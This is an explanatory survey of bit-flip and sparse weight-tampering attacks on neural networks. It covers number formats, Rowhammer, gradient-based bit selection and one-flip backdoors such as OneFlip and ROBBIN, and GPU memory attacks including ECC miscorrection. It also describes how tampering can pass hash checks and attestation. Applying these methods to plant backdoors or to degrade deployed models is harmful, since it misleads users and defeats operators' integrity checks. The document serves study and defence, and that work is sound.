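# Sparse weight tampering and bit-flip attacks that change what a model knows

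## How a model's weights are stored and how they can be changed

A neural network computes its output from its input and a large set of stored numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and in ordinary use they then stay fixed. A language model has no separate list of facts, so what it can tell a user about chemistry or the capital of France depends on its weights. Anyone who can change the weights can change the answers. Researchers have shown that changing a handful of stored digits among billions can be enough, and in some cases changing only one.

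An attacker can edit the file that holds the weights, alter the copy in a computer's memory while the model runs, or cause a hardware error on purpose, which is called fault injection. The smallest possible alteration is a bit flip, which changes one stored binary digit (a bit) from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Many published experiments involve no faulty memory. For instance, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, change the bit in software and leave the physical side out of their study. A simulated flip measures the damage a fault would do, but not whether an attacker could cause the fault.

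### Weights, layers and answers

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. A tokenizer turns the prompt into a list of token numbers, and the model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. In Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta with about 7 billion weights, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors pass through 32 layers in sequence. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. These dimensions come from *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026), a study of how the serving program vLLM starts up. The 22 models tested in the study have between 24 and 60 layers.

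Most of the weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A layer multiplies the incoming vector x by a weight matrix W to get a new vector y, whose i-th entry is

y_i = W_i1·x_1 + W_i2·x_2 + W_i3·x_3 + …

A single feed-forward matrix in Llama 2-7B is 4,096 by 11,008, or about 45 million weights. After the last layer, the model computes a score for each of the roughly 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. The model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because its weights together give "Paris" the highest score.

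In this formula, changing the weight W_ij by δ changes y_i by δ·x_j for every token of every prompt. The effect is small where x_j is close to zero and may be large where x_j is large. One altered weight can therefore affect some prompts and leave others nearly unchanged, unless δ is so large that δ·x_j outweighs the rest of the sum even when x_j is small.

### Why some bits matter more than others

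How large δ gets depends on which bit flips. A common format for weights is 16-bit floating point, which has one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction. The value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction/1024)

The number 0.5 has sign 0, exponent 14 (in binary, 01110) and fraction 0. Flipping one of its bits gives these results:

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
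| Sign | −0.5 |
| Exponent, top bit | 32,768 |
| Exponent, second bit | about 0.002 |
| Exponent, third bit | about 0.03 |
| Exponent, fourth bit | 0.125 |
| Exponent, lowest bit | 1 |
| Fraction, top bit | 0.75 |
| Fraction, lowest bit | about 0.5005 |

Only one of the sixteen bits makes the number huge when flipped. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the value by 2^16, or 65,536. This bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2 in magnitude. Trained weights are mostly well below 1, so nearly every weight stored in this format has one bit that can make it thousands of times larger than its neighbors.

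The 32-bit format has eight exponent bits and subtracts 127 instead of 15, so the same flip turns 0.5 into 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. It turns 1.5 into "not a number" (NaN), an error value. The stored exponent of 1.5 is 127, or 01111111, and flipping the top bit makes all eight bits 1. The standard reserves that pattern for infinity if the fraction is zero and for NaN if it is not, and the fraction of 1.5 is not zero. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly gives the result for 1.5 as about 3.1 × 10^38. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is popular for neural networks, also has eight exponent bits and behaves the same way.

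NaN is usually a bad outcome for an attacker. Any sum that includes it is also NaN, and *SBFA* (2025), a paper on single-bit-flip attacks, notes that such values can trigger runtime errors, which expose the tampering.

To save memory, operators often convert weights to 8-bit integers, a step called quantization. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, each matrix has one scale, equal to its largest absolute weight divided by 127, and each weight is divided by that scale and rounded to an integer. The top bit of the integer counts for −128, and the others count for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The integer 5 is stored as 00000101. Flipping its lowest bit gives 4, while flipping its top bit gives −128 + 5 = −123. If the largest absolute weight in the matrix is 0.635, the scale is 0.005, and the top-bit flip changes the weight from 0.025 to −0.615.

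A single flip in this format can change a weight by at most 128 times the scale, which is just over the size of the largest weight in the matrix. Floating point has no such limit, but integer weights are not safe either. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports a test in which software randomly flipped three in every 10,000 bits in the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, or many thousands of bits per trial. Most of the 500 trials left the model close to normal. In 26 of them, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose above 100, which the researchers counted as catastrophic. When they analyzed representative failures, they found single bits that could reproduce the collapse on their own.

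### How Rowhammer flips a bit

Almost every computer uses dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) as its main memory. Each cell stores one bit as the presence or absence of electric charge in a capacitor. The cells lie in rows, and all the cells in a row share a wire that opens them for reading. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every row by reading it and writing it back within a fixed time, which was 64 milliseconds for the chips that Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) examined. Their paper, *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, showed that opening one row repeatedly makes some cells in nearby rows leak faster. If such a cell loses too much charge before its next refresh, its bit changes, and the refresh then restores the wrong value. A program can cause this effect, now known as Rowhammer, without writing to the damaged row or having permission to do so. Kim and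 colleagues produced errors in 110 of 129 memory modules, including all the tested modules made in 2012 and 2013.

Physicists and engineers are still working out the details. *A Unified Device-Level Physical Framework for DRAM Read Disturbance* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the loss to defects in the silicon that catch and release electrons, voltage swings that spill from one row's wire onto the next, and extra leakage caused by the voltage on the wires that run down the columns. A companion paper, *A Principled Architecture-Level Error Model* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), explains that a few cells with an especially effective defect fail first, and that the defect's position determines whether the bit goes from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. An attacker therefore cannot flip just any bit, because manufacturing determines which cells are weak. The companion paper's model predicted the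 failure point about as well for one stack of HBM2, a memory type found on some graphics processors, as for 24 ordinary modules. Smaller cells have made the problem worse. In *Retrospective*, which looks back on a 2014 paper he co-wrote, Mutlu (2023) reported that newer chips without protection fail after far fewer activations and that nobody had yet found an efficient and completely secure remedy. One partial defense is error-correcting codes, extra stored bits that let memory detect and repair a limited number of flips.

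### From the publisher to the graphics card

Rowhammer is one way to change the weights, but it works only while they are in memory. Before that, they are stored in a file. One widely used format is Safetensors, which *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes as a header followed by the raw weight data, with no executable code. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public model repository, introduced it to replace an older kind of file that could carry a malicious program. Safetensors removes that danger but does not verify that the weights are the ones the publisher released, which is what digital signatures are for.

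When an operator starts the model, the serving program reads the file into main memory and copies the weights to the memory of the graphics card (GPU), which does most of the arithmetic. A model with 1.8 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 3.6 gigabytes. Loading took between half a second and five seconds for the models Kabakibo and colleagues timed, with the files already in main memory. The weights may then stay on the card for as long as the server runs. *The Ingestion Tax* (2026) explains that on some machines, where the processor and the GPU share memory or have a suitable link, the GPU can skip the copy and read the file's contents directly from main memory. On such a machine, changing those shared pages changes the weights the model is using.

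| Where the weights are | Who could change them there |
|---|---|
| Publisher's training and build systems | The publisher's staff, or an intruder in those systems |
| Repository and download | The repository's operator, someone with a stolen uploader account, or whoever controls an unprotected connection |
| File on the operator's disk | An administrator, or any program with permission to write to the file |
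| Main memory | The serving program, the operating system, or the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines); through a memory fault, possibly another customer's program |
| GPU memory | The serving program, the GPU driver, a privileged host, or a device with direct access to memory; through a memory fault, possibly another program on the same card |

Much of this list follows the threat model in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025), which treats the repository, the storage, the host's operating system and the hypervisor as potentially hostile. *PAL*M* (2026) similarly assumes that whoever controls the host machine can read and alter any memory outside a protected boundary. Both threat models describe what an attacker might be able to do, and neither is a record of actual attacks. Most of the people in the table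 need access that would also let them do a lot of other harm. Rowhammer is different because the attacker may have no permission to write to the weights.

Confidential computing is the usual name for hardware that creates such a protected boundary. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that weights normally sit unencrypted in host memory during use, and that confidential computing encrypts them and guards them against alteration on the processor, on the GPU and on the links between the two. They found that it reduced throughput by about 1 to 3 percent in well-configured systems answering prompts. They assumed that the protection works and tested only its effect on performance. Even perfect protection would begin only when the weights enter the boundary, so it would also protect a file that someone had altered earlier.

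### Degradation and redirection

A degradation attack makes a model generally worse or useless. Wang and colleagues study this type, which lowers accuracy without targeting any particular output. A redirection attack changes chosen answers and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. For example, the model might name the wrong capital for one country and answer every other question as before.

Redirection is harder than degradation because the attacker has to make the chosen answer wrong in the intended way while keeping everything else right. A degradation attack only has to find one of the many ways to damage the model. *TFL* (2026), a paper on targeted bit flips in language models, says that early attacks focused on destroying accuracy, while some later ones produce wrong answers in fluent, natural language. An attack that leaves the model fluent but wrong about everything is still a degradation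 attack.

A backdoor also narrows the target, because the planted behavior appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. Some attacks fit none of these descriptions well. Lin and colleagues flip bits that make a model slow to end its answers, which harms whoever pays by the token. In the worst case, the output grew to 87 times its normal length but kept most of its meaning.

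### Sparse, low-rank and local changes

Papers on weight tampering often describe a change as "small", but the word can refer to quite different properties. If W is the original weight matrix, the altered matrix is W + D, where D is the change in the weights.

A sparse change alters few stored numbers or bits, so nearly every entry of D is zero. Bit-flip attacks are the standard example.

A low-rank change can be described with relatively few numbers but may alter every weight in the matrix. In the simplest case, rank one, the entry of D in row i and column j is u_i·v_j, where u and v are lists of numbers. For the Llama 2-7B matrix with 45 million weights, the two lists contain 15,104 numbers in total. The layer's new output is Wx + u(v·x), which is the old output plus a fixed vector u multiplied by a number that measures how well the input x matches v. If x does not match v, the output stays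 almost unchanged. Low-rank changes therefore suit knowledge editing, which means changing what a trained model says about a fact by altering its weights directly, without retraining it.

A local change is confined to one layer or component, where it can alter any number of weights. Retraining one whole layer, for example, would be local but not sparse, and usually not low-rank.

These properties overlap. A single bit flip is sparse, local and rank one, because the matrix of changes has only one nonzero entry. Fifty flips scattered across all the layers are sparse but not local. A rank-one edit to one matrix is local but usually not sparse, so a defense that counts altered weights would count millions of changes for a single edit. Claims that "a small change" is easy to make or hard to find need to specify which property makes the change small.

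### Two meanings of "stealthy"

Papers also use the word "stealthy" in different senses. Lin and colleagues use it to mean that the model responds normally to ordinary prompts, so users and routine tests don't detect the attack, and they require the attacked model to keep its benchmark scores largely intact. *SBFA* uses the word much more loosely, for a flip that wrecks the model without producing invalid numbers that would stop the program.

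A good test score is weak evidence that a model is answering normally. Wang and colleagues tested 64 bit flips, one at a time, on Llama 2-7B, using flips picked by one search method. At least 14 of them lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice exam by less than a tenth but made the model give the same response, usually "A", to more than half of the questions. An operator who watched only accuracy could easily have missed the change.

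In its other sense, "stealthy" means that an integrity check still passes even though the weights have changed. A typical check computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the whole file, and compares it with the publisher's. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different hash. But Spoczynski and Melara point out that the processor usually does this check before the weights reach the GPU, so it misses any later change. Hashing the file again would not help, because the file is still correct. The operator needs runtime integrity, which is assurance that the weights now in memory are the ones that were approved.

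Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which firmware and software it is running. By default, it does not show whether a model's weights have changed. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the report from an NVIDIA GPU identifies its firmware and driver. Both can be genuine even when a weight in the card's memory has changed from 0.5 to −0.5.

An attack can be hard to detect from a model's answers but easy to detect by checking its stored file, or the reverse. An edited file that changes a single fact may pass every routine test of the model's answers and still fail the first hash comparison. A memory fault that makes the model produce gibberish is obvious to every user, but a hash check won't detect it because the stored file is unchanged.

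## Bit flips in image classifiers, from lost accuracy to one chosen error

An image classifier scores every possible label and picks the one with the highest score. Most of the early research on weight tampering used these models because damage to them is easy to measure as a drop in accuracy, the share of test images that get the right label. Researchers usually report accuracy on one of three public datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny color photographs in ten classes) or ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Random guessing scores 10 percent on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.1 percent on ImageNet.

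### One fault at a time

In 2017, Liu, Wei and colleagues showed that an attacker could make a network give an image a chosen label by changing one stored number. That number was a bias, a constant the network adds to one neuron's output. According to the comparison in *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020), the attack produced the wanted label every time in a test on 100 images but left the model only 60 percent accurate. The network adds the bias for every image, so changing it also changes the labels of other images. Another method from the 2017 paper kept accuracy at about 82 percent but needed 198 changes.

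In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) measured how common such weak points are by flipping one bit at a time, in software, in 19 classifiers with 32-bit floating-point weights. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits made the model lose more than a tenth of its accuracy. They tested every bit of every weight in the eight MNIST models. Doing the same for VGG-16, an ImageNet model with 138 million weights, would have taken about 942 days, so for the ImageNet models they sampled 20,000 weights and flipped only the top exponent bit.

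In 18 of the 19 models, between 40 and 51 percent of the weights were vulnerable, and every model had at least one weight in which a bit flip could destroy more than 90 percent of its accuracy. In the five models for which Hong and colleagues broke down the results by direction, every damaging flip went from 0 to 1. This is to be expected, since a flip from 1 to 0 in the exponent can only shrink a number.

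ReLU, a function that most of these networks apply after each layer, protected about half of the weights by replacing negative values with zero. When a bit flip makes a negative weight enormous, the result is usually an enormous negative value, which ReLU sets to zero. When Hong and colleagues swapped ReLU for a variant that lets negative values through, the vulnerable share of one small model's weights rose from 50 to 99 percent. Storing the weights as 8-bit integers reduced the vulnerable share from 49 percent to zero in an MNIST model with about 62,600 weights.

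They also looked for single flips that would give one chosen image one chosen wrong label while reducing the model's accuracy by less than 5 percent. Such flips were rarer, but a CIFAR-10 model with 2.5 million weights still had about 8,000 weights where one would work for one pair of classes. So in 2019 it was already possible, at least in software, to change a single image's label to a chosen one by flipping one bit.

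The Rowhammer part of the study simulated attacks using flips recorded from 12 memory setups. In one test, the simulated attacker had no control over where in the classifier's process the flips landed. VGG-16 still lost more than a tenth of its accuracy in an average of 15.6 out of 25 runs. The number ranged from 24 runs on the memory with the most recorded flips to one on the memory with the fewest.

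### Thirteen bits in 93 million

*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) showed that integer weights, which had looked like a good defense after these results, protect a model far better against random bit flips than against chosen ones. Its main example was ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier whose 11.7 million weights take up 93,516,096 bits in 8-bit form. Testing every bit separately would take 93 million trials, and testing combinations would be infeasible, so the attack uses gradients to narrow the search.

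During training, a program computes a loss L, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. It also computes the gradient ∂L/∂w for each weight w, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and the attack uses the same calculation to raise it. In the 8-bit format described earlier, a weight with scale s has the value

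w = s·(−128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + … + b₀)

where each b is 0 or 1. The gradient for one of the seven lower bits is therefore

∂L/∂b_i = s·2^i·∂L/∂w

and for the top bit it is −128·s·∂L/∂w. The result is large when the model is sensitive to the weight and the bit counts for a lot within it. Its sign gives the harmful direction. If the gradient is positive, changing the bit from 0 to 1 should raise the loss, and a bit that is already 1 is no use to the attacker. A single backward pass through the network gives these numbers for every bit.

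A gradient predicts only the effect of a small change, and flipping the top bit of a weight is a large one. Rakin and colleagues therefore used gradients only to shortlist bits. They measured the actual damage from flipping each shortlisted bit, kept the most harmful flip and then recalculated the gradients, since each flip changes the sensitivity of all the other bits. The method needs the model's full weights and a few hundred sample images, but not the training data.

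Flipping a median of 13 bits over five trials, about one in seven million, reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 from 69.5 percent to below 0.2 percent, which is close to random guessing. The paper's abstract gives the starting accuracy as 69.8 percent, but that is the accuracy of the floating-point model. The larger ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 were no safer, as each needed 11 flips.

For comparison, Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in the same 8-bit model, which lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. This shows how much the choice of bits matters, but 100 flips is only about one in a million of the model's bits. Heavier random damage can harm a model more, as in the OPT-125M test described earlier.

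Random flips are much more dangerous in floating point. Rakin and colleagues report that flipping the top exponent bit of any one random weight was enough to make ResNet-18 malfunction. Measurements by Hong and colleagues suggest that this is an overstatement. In ResNet-50, the same kind of flip reduced accuracy by more than a tenth for about 48 percent of the sampled weights and did less harm for the rest.

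The damage also depends on which layer the flips are in. Rakin and colleagues cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 10 percent with 20 flips in the first layer, but accuracy stayed at about 85 percent when the 20 flips were in the last layer. They attribute the difference to early errors growing as later layers multiply them, although they add that this explanation may be too simple for other network designs.

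### DeepHammer and real memory

The 13 flips were simulated, although *T-BFA* wrongly describes them as a result on a real computer. In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) flipped bits in physical memory, using Rowhammer on DDR3, an older generation of DRAM. The attacking program ran without special privileges on the same machine as the classifier, and the attacker knew all the model's weights.

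Only weak memory cells flip, so Yao and colleagues had to find bits that would harm the model and that they could physically flip. They succeeded on 12 combinations of model and dataset, including two speech-recognition models, using 2 to 24 flips each. The accuracy of MobileNet-V2, a compact ImageNet model, fell from 72 to 0.2 percent after two flips. ResNet-18 needed 24 flips, compared with 13 in the earlier simulation. The memory's limits may not explain that difference, since the much smaller ResNet-20 needed 21 flips with those limits and 20 without them.

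The attack took less than ten minutes, but surveying the memory beforehand took hours. The modules were also very vulnerable, with about 600,000 flippable bits. To estimate what would happen on better memory, Yao and colleagues discarded most of the weak cells from their records and searched again. With one weak cell in a thousand left, the attack still ruined two of four CIFAR-10 models. It fell short on VGG-16 and failed on ResNet-20, which has only 270,000 weights and so offers few weights to target.

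Yao and colleagues were surprised to find that unintended bit flips reduced the damage. The chosen flips work in combination, and additional random flips can undo part of their effect. The researchers therefore had to make the memory flip exactly the chosen bits.

Most of the ruined models gave nearly every image the same label. Yao and colleagues could choose that label by computing the gradients on images from a single class, and 18 flips made the model assign it to 99.63 percent of all test images. Although the attacker controls the answer, this is still a degradation attack because the model is useless for anything else.

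Later researchers did similar damage without changing the weights, so a check that covers only the weights would miss their attacks. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) reports that an average of 1.4 flips in a classifier's compiled program code destroyed its accuracy, even when the model used integer weights. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) needed only one flip in the code that runs the model.

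### Choosing the wrong answer

To redirect only some images, an attacker has to make the changed weights matter for those images and not for others. Rakin, He and Fan (2019) did this in *TBT* with a backdoor called the Targeted Bit Trojan, which is triggered by a patch of pixels covering about a tenth of the image. In the last layer, the score for a label is a sum of products W_j·x_j, where the x_j are outputs of the previous layer. They designed the patch to make a few of the x_j very large and altered the matching weights so that those large values raise the score of the attacker's label. Without the patch, the same x_j stay in their usual range and the altered weights have less effect.

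The paper's main result is that 84 bit flips in an 8-bit ResNet-18 made it assign the chosen label to 92 percent of patched CIFAR-10 images. The flips also cut accuracy on normal images from 91.9 to 82.3 percent, a drop an operator could well notice. Preserving more of that accuracy took more flips: with 413, accuracy stayed at 89 percent and the attack succeeded 93 percent of the time. On ImageNet, changing 150 weights gave a success rate of 99.98 percent and left accuracy at 69.1 percent. The attack was less effective on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, where a VGG-16 model's accuracy fell from 99.6 to 73.9 percent and the trigger worked only 74 percent of the time. Rakin and colleagues made all these changes in software and left the physical bit flips to other researchers.

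Attacks that use a trigger require the attacker to alter the image as well as the model, whereas T-BFA redirects a whole class of unaltered images. Rakin and colleagues reused the gradient search but changed its goal to reward flips that made the model label one class as another and penalize flips that disturbed the remaining classes. In an 8-bit ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, an average of 27 flips made the model label hens as geese in all 25 test photographs, none of which had been used in the search.

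Rakin and colleagues call this version of the attack "stealthy", although accuracy fell from 69.2 to about 59 percent. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 kept between 31 and 88 percent accuracy depending on the pair of classes, and the paper uses the 88 percent result in its comparison with rival methods. Rakin and colleagues also tried T-BFA with Rowhammer on DDR3 memory. Two bit flips made a VGG-11 model misclassify 98.6 percent of the images in one CIFAR-10 class as another chosen class and lowered its accuracy from 91.6 to 80.6 percent.

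*Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) narrows the target to one image, again without a trigger. Its example is a face recognition system that makes a mistake on one input. The paper argues that a visible patch is easy to detect and that misclassifying a whole class may attract attention.

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) returned to triggers in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, presented at the USENIX Security conference. Their attack, OneFlip, reduced the number of flips to one. They tested it on ResNet-18, a variant of that model, VGG-16 and a vision transformer, all with floating-point weights, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a set of German traffic signs. On average, the trigger worked 99.6 percent of the time and accuracy on normal images fell by only 0.06 percent. According to a press article reposted by CISO2CISO, the demonstration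 used a 16-gigabyte Samsung DDR3 memory module.

One-flip backdoors soon worked on integer weights too. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, presented at a computer vision conference later in 2025, describes one for quantized models with an average success rate of 98.9 percent on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet. Six years earlier, the Targeted Bit Trojan needed hundreds of flips to backdoor an 8-bit model while keeping its accuracy close to normal.

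### ROBBIN and the unintended flips

A design that needs only one flip assumes that the memory will produce that flip and no others, which rarely happens in real modules. When an attacker disturbs a row of memory, every sufficiently weak cell nearby may flip, including cells that hold other weights. The pattern of flips also differs between modules, even those of the same make.

Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, published in August 2026, tested what this does to earlier attacks. They used three 8-gigabyte modules of DDR4, the generation after DDR3, from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. About 7 percent of the memory pages (blocks of 4,096 bytes) on the SK Hynix module contained cells that flipped, compared with 37 percent on the Micron module and 61 percent on the Samsung one. They then repeated OneFlip on CIFAR-10 models and counted every flip that occurred:

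| Module | ResNet-20: trigger success | ResNet-20: accuracy | VGG-16: trigger success | VGG-16: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | held up well | held up well | 77.3% | 75.2% |
| Micron | 83.2% | 77.7% | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| Samsung | 66.7% | 64.2% | 70.1% | 66.7% |

Before the attack, ResNet-20 was 90.2 percent accurate and VGG-16 was 93.3 percent accurate. A backdoor that lowers accuracy to 52.5 percent is no longer hidden. The stray flips sometimes hit an exponent bit, which may make a floating-point model unusable. These results come from the developers of a competing method, who set the trigger size and hammering intensity, so OneFlip might do better under conditions chosen to suit it. Even so, the gap between these figures and an average accuracy loss of 0.06 percent is too large to ignore.

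ROBBIN reverses the order of the design by starting with a record of the flips that a particular module produces, then looking for a way to make all of them, wanted and unwanted, add up to a backdoor. It does not try to minimize the number of flips. In 8-bit models, it used 70 to 86 flips for ResNet-20 and 201 to 434 for VGG-16. On all three modules and in both number formats, the trigger worked close to 90 percent of the time or better, and accuracy stayed above 83 percent. When Roy and colleagues removed the step that accounts for unintended flips, the trigger's success rate could not exceed 50 percent without a loss of accuracy. This comparison supports their argument better than the one with OneFlip, because the rest of the method stayed the same.

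The backdoor still causes a noticeable loss of accuracy. The 8-bit ResNet-20 dropped from 90.7 percent to an average of 85.4 percent, although VGG-16 lost only about two points.

The success rate also needs a baseline, because the trigger is a patch designed to push the model toward the chosen label and can sometimes do so without any tampering. When Roy and colleagues kept the weights of ResNet-20 away from the weak cells, the patch alone produced the attacker's label 62 percent of the time in the 8-bit model and 49 percent in the floating-point one. The full attack on the same module reached 95 and 90 percent, so the flips added 33 and 41 percentage points. Without a similar baseline, it is hard to tell how much of a 90 percent success rate for any triggered attack comes from the changed weights.

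Roy and colleagues also tried the method on an 8-bit ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 84.4 percent and accuracy fell from 90.9 to 87.3 percent. On ImageNet, they report 97.7 percent success and a fall in accuracy from 88.8 to 84.9 percent. The 88.8 percent starting figure is odd because the 8-bit ResNet-50 in *Bit-Flip Attack* got 75.8 percent of ImageNet right with one guess per image and 92.8 percent with five. The ROBBIN figure may come from a different measure or a subset of the images, so the two papers' ImageNet results are not directly comparable.

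The attacker must know the weights, run a program on the same machine as the model, and have surveyed that machine's memory in advance. The changes disappear when the operator reloads the model from its file, which limits how long the backdoor lasts but also hides it from an inspector who loads a fresh copy.

### What small classifiers can show about larger models

The arithmetic of number formats is the same in a model of any size. In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. They flipped bits in the intermediate results that the server stores for reuse, which are not weights but use the same bfloat16 format. Flips in the upper exponent bits caused almost all of the garbled output, and the top exponent bit alone caused about 72 percent of it. Flips in 13 of the 16 bit positions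 usually left the text readable, though often altered. They flipped the bits in software and did not show that an attacker could reach them in real memory.

The contrast between random and chosen flips should also hold more widely, since it depends on gradients, which any network trained with them has. But these results are too inconsistent to predict how many flips a model a thousand times larger would need. In the *Bit-Flip Attack* tests, the number barely changed as the ResNet models grew. In *DeepHammer*, VGG-16 needed 13 flips on CIFAR-10 and the slightly smaller VGG-11 needed three, while the tiny ResNet-20 needed 21.

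Model size affects the physical side of the attack in two ways. A larger model occupies more memory, so more of its sensitive bits will lie on weak cells. That may have helped on the degraded memory in *DeepHammer*, where the attack reached its goal on AlexNet and VGG-11 but not on the tiny ResNet-20, although it also missed its goal on VGG-16, the largest of the four. But a larger model also has more weights that stray flips can hit. On the Micron module, OneFlip lowered VGG-16's accuracy by 40.8 points and ResNet-20's by only 12.5. On the Samsung module, the losses were almost equal, at 26.6 and 26.0 points. Roy and colleagues leave larger models and transformers, the design behind current language models, to future work. OneFlip included a vision transformer, but as an image classifier.

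Classifiers and language models differ most in what counts as an answer. A classifier has one score per label, so an attacker who wants "goose" has to raise that label's score above the others. A language model writes its answer token by token, and users can ask about the same fact in many ways. Getting a classifier to label 25 photographs of hens as geese is a complete success by the standards of an image test. To make a language model give the wrong capital for one country, an attacker would have to make the error persist across rewordings, follow-up questions and translations, while keeping every other capital right. None of the classifier experiments tests anything comparable.

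These attacks also took place mostly in ordinary main memory. The weights of large language models are usually stored on graphics cards, which have different memory chips and present different obstacles. A separate line of work, beginning with GPUHammer, produced damaging flips there.

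## Bit flips in graphics-card memory, from GPUHammer to GPUThor

Workstation and gaming graphics cards mostly have GDDR memory, while the larger data-center cards have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked chips. No one published a Rowhammer flip on a discrete graphics card until summer 2025. By August 2026, researchers had gone from eight flips on one card to tens of thousands, and from ruining a classifier to taking control of the host computer.

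### Eight flips on an RTX A6000

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), from the University of Toronto, describes a bit-flip attack on the NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. Such cards had been hard to attack. Reading from their memory takes up to four times as long as reading from main memory, so a program can't disturb a row as often. The chips also refresh their rows more frequently, and NVIDIA does not publish how addresses correspond to physical rows. An undocumented defense in the chips refreshes the neighbors of any row that a program opens unusually often.

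The researchers got past these obstacles and tested four banks (separate blocks of memory rows), totaling about half a gigabyte. They found eight flips, with at least one in each bank. Later articles sometimes credit GPUHammer with 16 flips per gigabyte, which is the same result scaled up.

GPUHammer then used the flips against five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. One flip in the top exponent bit of a weight was enough to push any of the five models below 1 percent accuracy. The most accurate model fell from 80 to 0.1 percent, no better than guessing. Hong and colleagues had measured the same weakness in software six years earlier, and GPUHammer showed that an attacker could exploit it on a real graphics card.

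The attacker must be able to run ordinary programs on the card while the victim's model is in its memory, but doesn't need administrator rights. This can happen when a cloud company lets several customers take turns on one card. GPUHammer also assumes that error-correcting code (ECC) is off. This is realistic, since *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found two cloud providers renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

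NVIDIA learned of the attack in January 2025, confirmed the problem and advised customers to turn ECC on. All eight flips were isolated single-bit errors, which ECC can repair. NVIDIA's July 2025 notice, quoted in The Hacker News's *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), cites the Toronto results as showing that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem". According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, the advice covered several generations of workstation and data-center cards, back to Volta.

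Lin and colleagues estimate on the project's website that ECC slows machine-learning models on an A6000 by up to 10 percent and takes up 6.25 percent of the card's memory, or 3 of its 48 gigabytes.

### What ECC does with one, two and three flips

These cards use a common type of ECC called single-error-correct, double-error-detect. When the card writes data, it also stores check bits computed from that data. Only certain combinations of data and check bits are valid, and any two valid combinations differ in at least four bits. If the card later reads an invalid combination, it looks for a valid one that differs from it in exactly one bit. If one exists, the card changes that bit and counts a corrected error. Otherwise it reports an uncorrectable error.

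A small textbook code with four data bits and four check bits works the same way. Two of its valid combinations are 00000000 and 11100001. If the memory should contain 00000000, flips have these effects:

| Flips | Memory now contains | Distance from 00000000 | Distance from 11100001 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10000000 | 1 bit | 3 bits | Repaired to 00000000 |
| Two | 11000000 | 2 bits | 2 bits | Uncorrectable error |
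| Three | 11100000 | 3 bits | 1 bit | "Repaired" to 11100001 |

After three flips, the nearest valid combination is the wrong one. The circuit flips a fourth bit to reach it, and the program receives wrong data that looks correct, which engineers call silent data corruption. A single flip in 11100001 would have left exactly the same stored bits, so no circuit could distinguish the two cases from those bits alone.

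NVIDIA does not publish its error-correcting code. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) worked out part of it from how an A6000 responded to bit flips. They concluded that every 16 bytes of data, enough for eight 16-bit weights, have one byte of check bits. They also observed a case where three bits flipped, and the card changed a fourth and logged a corrected error, as in the table.

The researchers' description of the code can't be quite right. A code that repairs every single flip and detects every double flip needs at least nine check bits for 16 bytes of data, but a byte has only eight. Either the card misses some double flips, or it combines its check bits in a way the tests did not reveal. The only silent error the researchers reported was the triple flip.

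### Control of the host machine

Three papers in spring 2026 demonstrated attacks that take over the whole computer by flipping bits in graphics memory. All three attacks target the tables that the card uses to keep each program inside its own part of memory. A flip in the right entry gives the attacker's program access to other programs' memory.

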